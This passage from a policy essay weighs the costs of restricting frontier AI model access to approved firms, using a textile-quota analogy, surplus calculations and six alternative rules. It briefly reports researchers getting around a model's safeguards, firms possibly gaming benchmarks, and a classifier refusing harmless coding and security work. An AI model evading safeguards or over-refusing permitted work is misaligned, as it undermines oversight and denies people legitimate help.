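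When the quotas ended, existing exporters lost about 12 percentage points of market share to firms that had not been exporting those products to those markets. State-owned firms lost about 15 points to private ones, which were three to five times as productive. If the most productive firms had held the licenses, as they would after an auction, those firms should have gained the most. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 17%, and 68% of the fall came from new exporters replacing old ones.

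From these shifts, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that ending the quotas raised the industry's productivity by about 21%. They then simulated an auction of the same quantity of licenses. About 71% of the gain came from no longer giving licenses to the wrong firms, and the other 29% from removing the limit itself. An auction would therefore have raised productivity by about 15 percentage points without allowing any more exports.

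The 71% is a rough figure because nobody knew exactly how officials had chosen the firms. The researchers modeled a political allocation and calibrated it so that new exporters replacing old ones accounted for 68% of the fall in prices, as they did in the data. They also note that the government may have had other aims, such as spreading jobs across regions, in which case the 15 points measure what it gave up to pursue them. Officials deciding which firms get AI access may likewise accept lower output by picking an electric utility over a software company to protect the electricity supply.

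Something similar can happen in the four-firm example if the firms differ in how much they gain from the model. Suppose the model lowers unit costs by 10 at two firms and by 2 at the other two.

| Who gets the model | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|
| All four firms | 427 |
| The two firms that gain most | 400 |
| The two firms that gain least | 62 |

The number of approved firms reveals little about how much output is lost. Limiting the model to two firms reduces output by only 27 if officials choose the best users, but choosing the wrong firms adds another 338 to the loss. Real differences between firms may be smaller, and officials may well choose good users by accident, since large technology companies matter for security and also gain a lot from AI.

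### When a restriction is worth its cost

Early access can cut attacks by letting defenders fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Everyone who uses the repaired software benefits, including excluded firms. In the game-theoretic model in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a long head start lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. Mosk, however, found no drop in the number of exploited flaws during Glasswing's first six months.

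In an appendix to *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson compares this benefit with the harm to the market. *E* is the expected damage if everyone gets the model, and *G* is the share of that damage that the restriction prevents. The restriction raises welfare if

*E* × *G* > the market surplus lost by restricting access

Besanson's printed formula adds the damage that the restriction fails to prevent when it should subtract it, but the intended comparison is clear from the text. In the original four-firm example, limiting the model to two firms costs 224. If open access would cause 1,000 in damage, the limit must prevent at least 22.4% of that damage to break even.

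*G* is low when attackers can get similar help from other models, when an approved firm lets its access leak, or when defenders find flaws but don't fix them. It also shrinks over time. If open-weight models match the restricted model at hacking after four to seven months, the restriction prevents little damage from then on, while excluded firms keep losing output. That is a good reason to keep restrictions short, even if the first month is clearly worthwhile.

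The comparison also helps decide how many firms to approve. In the example, admitting a third firm adds 134 to total surplus and admitting a fourth adds 90. Each is worth admitting if the expected damage from its access is less than the surplus it adds. A hospital network that uses the model only to repair its own systems probably lowers expected damage, so it should be approved even if the model adds little to its output.

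If excluded firms producing $5 trillion a year would have used the new model immediately and raised their output by 1% with it, a 13-day delay would cost about $1.8 billion. With a gain of 0.2%, which is closer to what a few months of progress in models seems to be worth, the delay would cost about $360 million. Both figures are probably too high, because few firms adopt a model on its first day. To justify the delay, officials would have to expect it to prevent more damage than that, and they have published no estimate of their own.

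Mowshowitz thinks the first few weeks of government review do almost no harm, because AI companies need some of that time for other launch work anyway. He thinks delays of several months would erode the American lead, which he put at about nine months, so a two-month delay would leave about seven. A review delays the release of models but not their development.

### Six other rules

| Rule | Tier gap | Exclusivity | Lead time | How firms are selected |
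|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Unchanged | Unchanged until the date | Limited | Unchanged |
| Published criteria with appeal | Unchanged | Lower if more firms qualify | Unchanged | By rules that firms can check |
| Approval of uses, not firms | Only in uses that need approval | Lower | Unchanged for those uses | By purpose |
| Open access without dangerous functions | Only in the removed functions | None for ordinary work | None for ordinary work | Vetting for the removed functions only |
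| Auction of places | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Highest bidders |
| Besanson's transparency rule | Unchanged | Lower if firms with a similar need must get in | Depends on published conditions | By the AI company, subject to an audit |

**A fixed expiry date** limits both the damage to excluded firms and the reward for lobbying. If the list expired after 30 days, a place on it would be worth about $1.2 million, compared with $15 million a year in the earlier calculation. The June preview had no such date, and OpenAI only expected broader availability "in the coming weeks" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Trump's order doesn't limit the partners' head start either.

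A model may be just as dangerous on day 31, so officials could be allowed to extend the restriction if they publicly explain what they still need to fix. Without that requirement, they might renew it every month. An expiry date also doesn't stop the same firms from getting every new model first, and that repeated head start would cause most of the longer-term harm to competition.

**Published criteria** would help excluded firms most if they came with a quick appeal. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, consult the government's cybersecurity agencies and then publish criteria based on what an organization does. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the test for covered models and decides which models meet it. Federally funded research centers such as MITRE,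 which don't depend on AI companies for money, could check the test. The federation concedes that this would take more time and money, but considers that manageable because these centers already have the staff and secure facilities.

Clear criteria can still favor large firms, since a startup may never apply if the criteria require an expensive security audit. Companies may also satisfy a rule without being any safer. The startup founder Siméon Campos told Axios that AI companies might "game" the benchmarks used to decide which models face restrictions. Appeals also have to be fast to be useful. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit had produced no ruling when the government lifted the June controls a week later, and a firm left out of a 13-day preview would need an answer within two or three days.

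**Approving uses instead of firms** would let every bank use a restricted model to repair its software, not only the banks on the approved list. Anthropic's verification programs for security and the life sciences already work partly this way, although organizations still have to apply. Enforcement would be a problem because a firm approved for security work could be tempted to also use the model for product development. The AI company would have to monitor how customers use the model, which those with confidential data may not want.

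Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers of AI, for learning, exploration and frontier work. An independent body would assign each model to the highest tier required by any of four criteria: its abilities, its autonomy, the areas where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Only vetted organizations could use the top tier, so a firm that wanted a highly capable model only for drafting contracts would still need vetting. This could exclude far more firms than the 2026 lists did.

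Toh and Jain also oppose releasing the weights of frontier models, because anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. That is a serious safety argument, but a rule against releasing weights would also remove some of the best alternatives that excluded firms have. The White House framework doesn't restrict those alternatives.

Anthropic released Fable 5 under **open access with dangerous functions removed**. This rule does the least harm to ordinary firms, because they get the same model as everyone else for writing, coding and analysis. Access differs only in hacking and biology.

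Its weakness is that it depends on the safeguards working. Amazon's researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within days, and the stricter classifier that replaced them blocks harmless coding requests more often. Mowshowitz worried that officials might demand that AI companies prevent every such workaround, which he considers impossible. The safeguards also refuse legitimate work by security teams at unvetted firms. For most companies, though, having a few requests refused is much less harmful than losing the model altogether.

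An auction would give places to the firms that value them most, and the money would go to the public instead of to lobbyists. If two places were auctioned in the original four-firm example, each winner would pay up to 260. Starting in 2000, China tried auctioning up to 30% of the quotas on some textiles.

Auctions work better for textiles than for AI models that can hack. A small water utility can't outbid a large bank, even if it needs protection more. Firms would also bid based on the sales they could take from rivals, which don't benefit society as a whole, and a rich company might buy places just to keep them from competitors. The government would also be selling access to a product that belongs to an AI company. An auction makes more sense for places left over after critical infrastructure has access, but by then it would probably be simpler to let everyone in.

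**Besanson's transparency rule** would require an AI company that reserves a better model for some customers to publish its reasons in advance, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for releasing the model more widely. A restriction that met all three requirements would count as a genuine safety measure. Besanson judged that Glasswing met them in April, because Anthropic had explained Glasswing's purpose, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and promised a wider release once it had the right safeguards.

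It is hard to say who has a "comparable legitimate need." JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, and other large banks could reasonably have claimed the same need. The rule also sets no deadline for release. It might not have applied to Glasswing, because Besanson would impose it only on AI companies that meet four conditions, including a score above 0.5 for how widely they compete with their own customers, and the paper gives Anthropic 0.3 in cybersecurity. More importantly, the rule covers lists that AI companies choose, so the government would have to accept similar duties for the lists it chooses.

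### Proposals in Congress and from AI companies

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous AI model. It wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. These limits would also cover restrictions on open-weight models. The think tank calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to address some of these problems.

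Disclosure would do the most for excluded firms, because they could at least see who had been approved and why. If officials worry that a public list would tell hackers which companies hold powerful tools, they could publish only the criteria and the number of approved firms. Review by courts or Congress would help more with restrictions that last months than with short ones, which would usually end before either could act. The prospect of having to defend a decision in court might also make officials more careful. Mowshowitz expects Congress to take a long time to pass any such law.

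AI companies have mostly asked for broad access. Altman said OpenAI wanted a "more sustainable approach for future releases" than approving customers one by one, but did not say what that would be. Anthropic's June agreement to supply staff and computing power for government testing is a more concrete alternative. It lets the government check a model without choosing its customers, so no firm gains an advantage over its competitors.

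That arrangement is harder on smaller AI companies, which may not have staff and computing power to spare. It also gives the government more influence over developers, since officials could ask for a larger contribution each time. AI companies have a commercial interest in selling to everyone. In the bargaining example, the AI company earned 320 from four approved firms and 224 from two. So although AI companies' preference for testing over customer lists suits excluded firms, it is weak evidence that testing alone is safe enough.

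Some critics want the government to stop delaying releases. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Ending all restrictions would remove the gap in access between firms and any reason to lobby for approval. But it would give attackers a new model capable of hacking on the same day as the people who have to fix the software.
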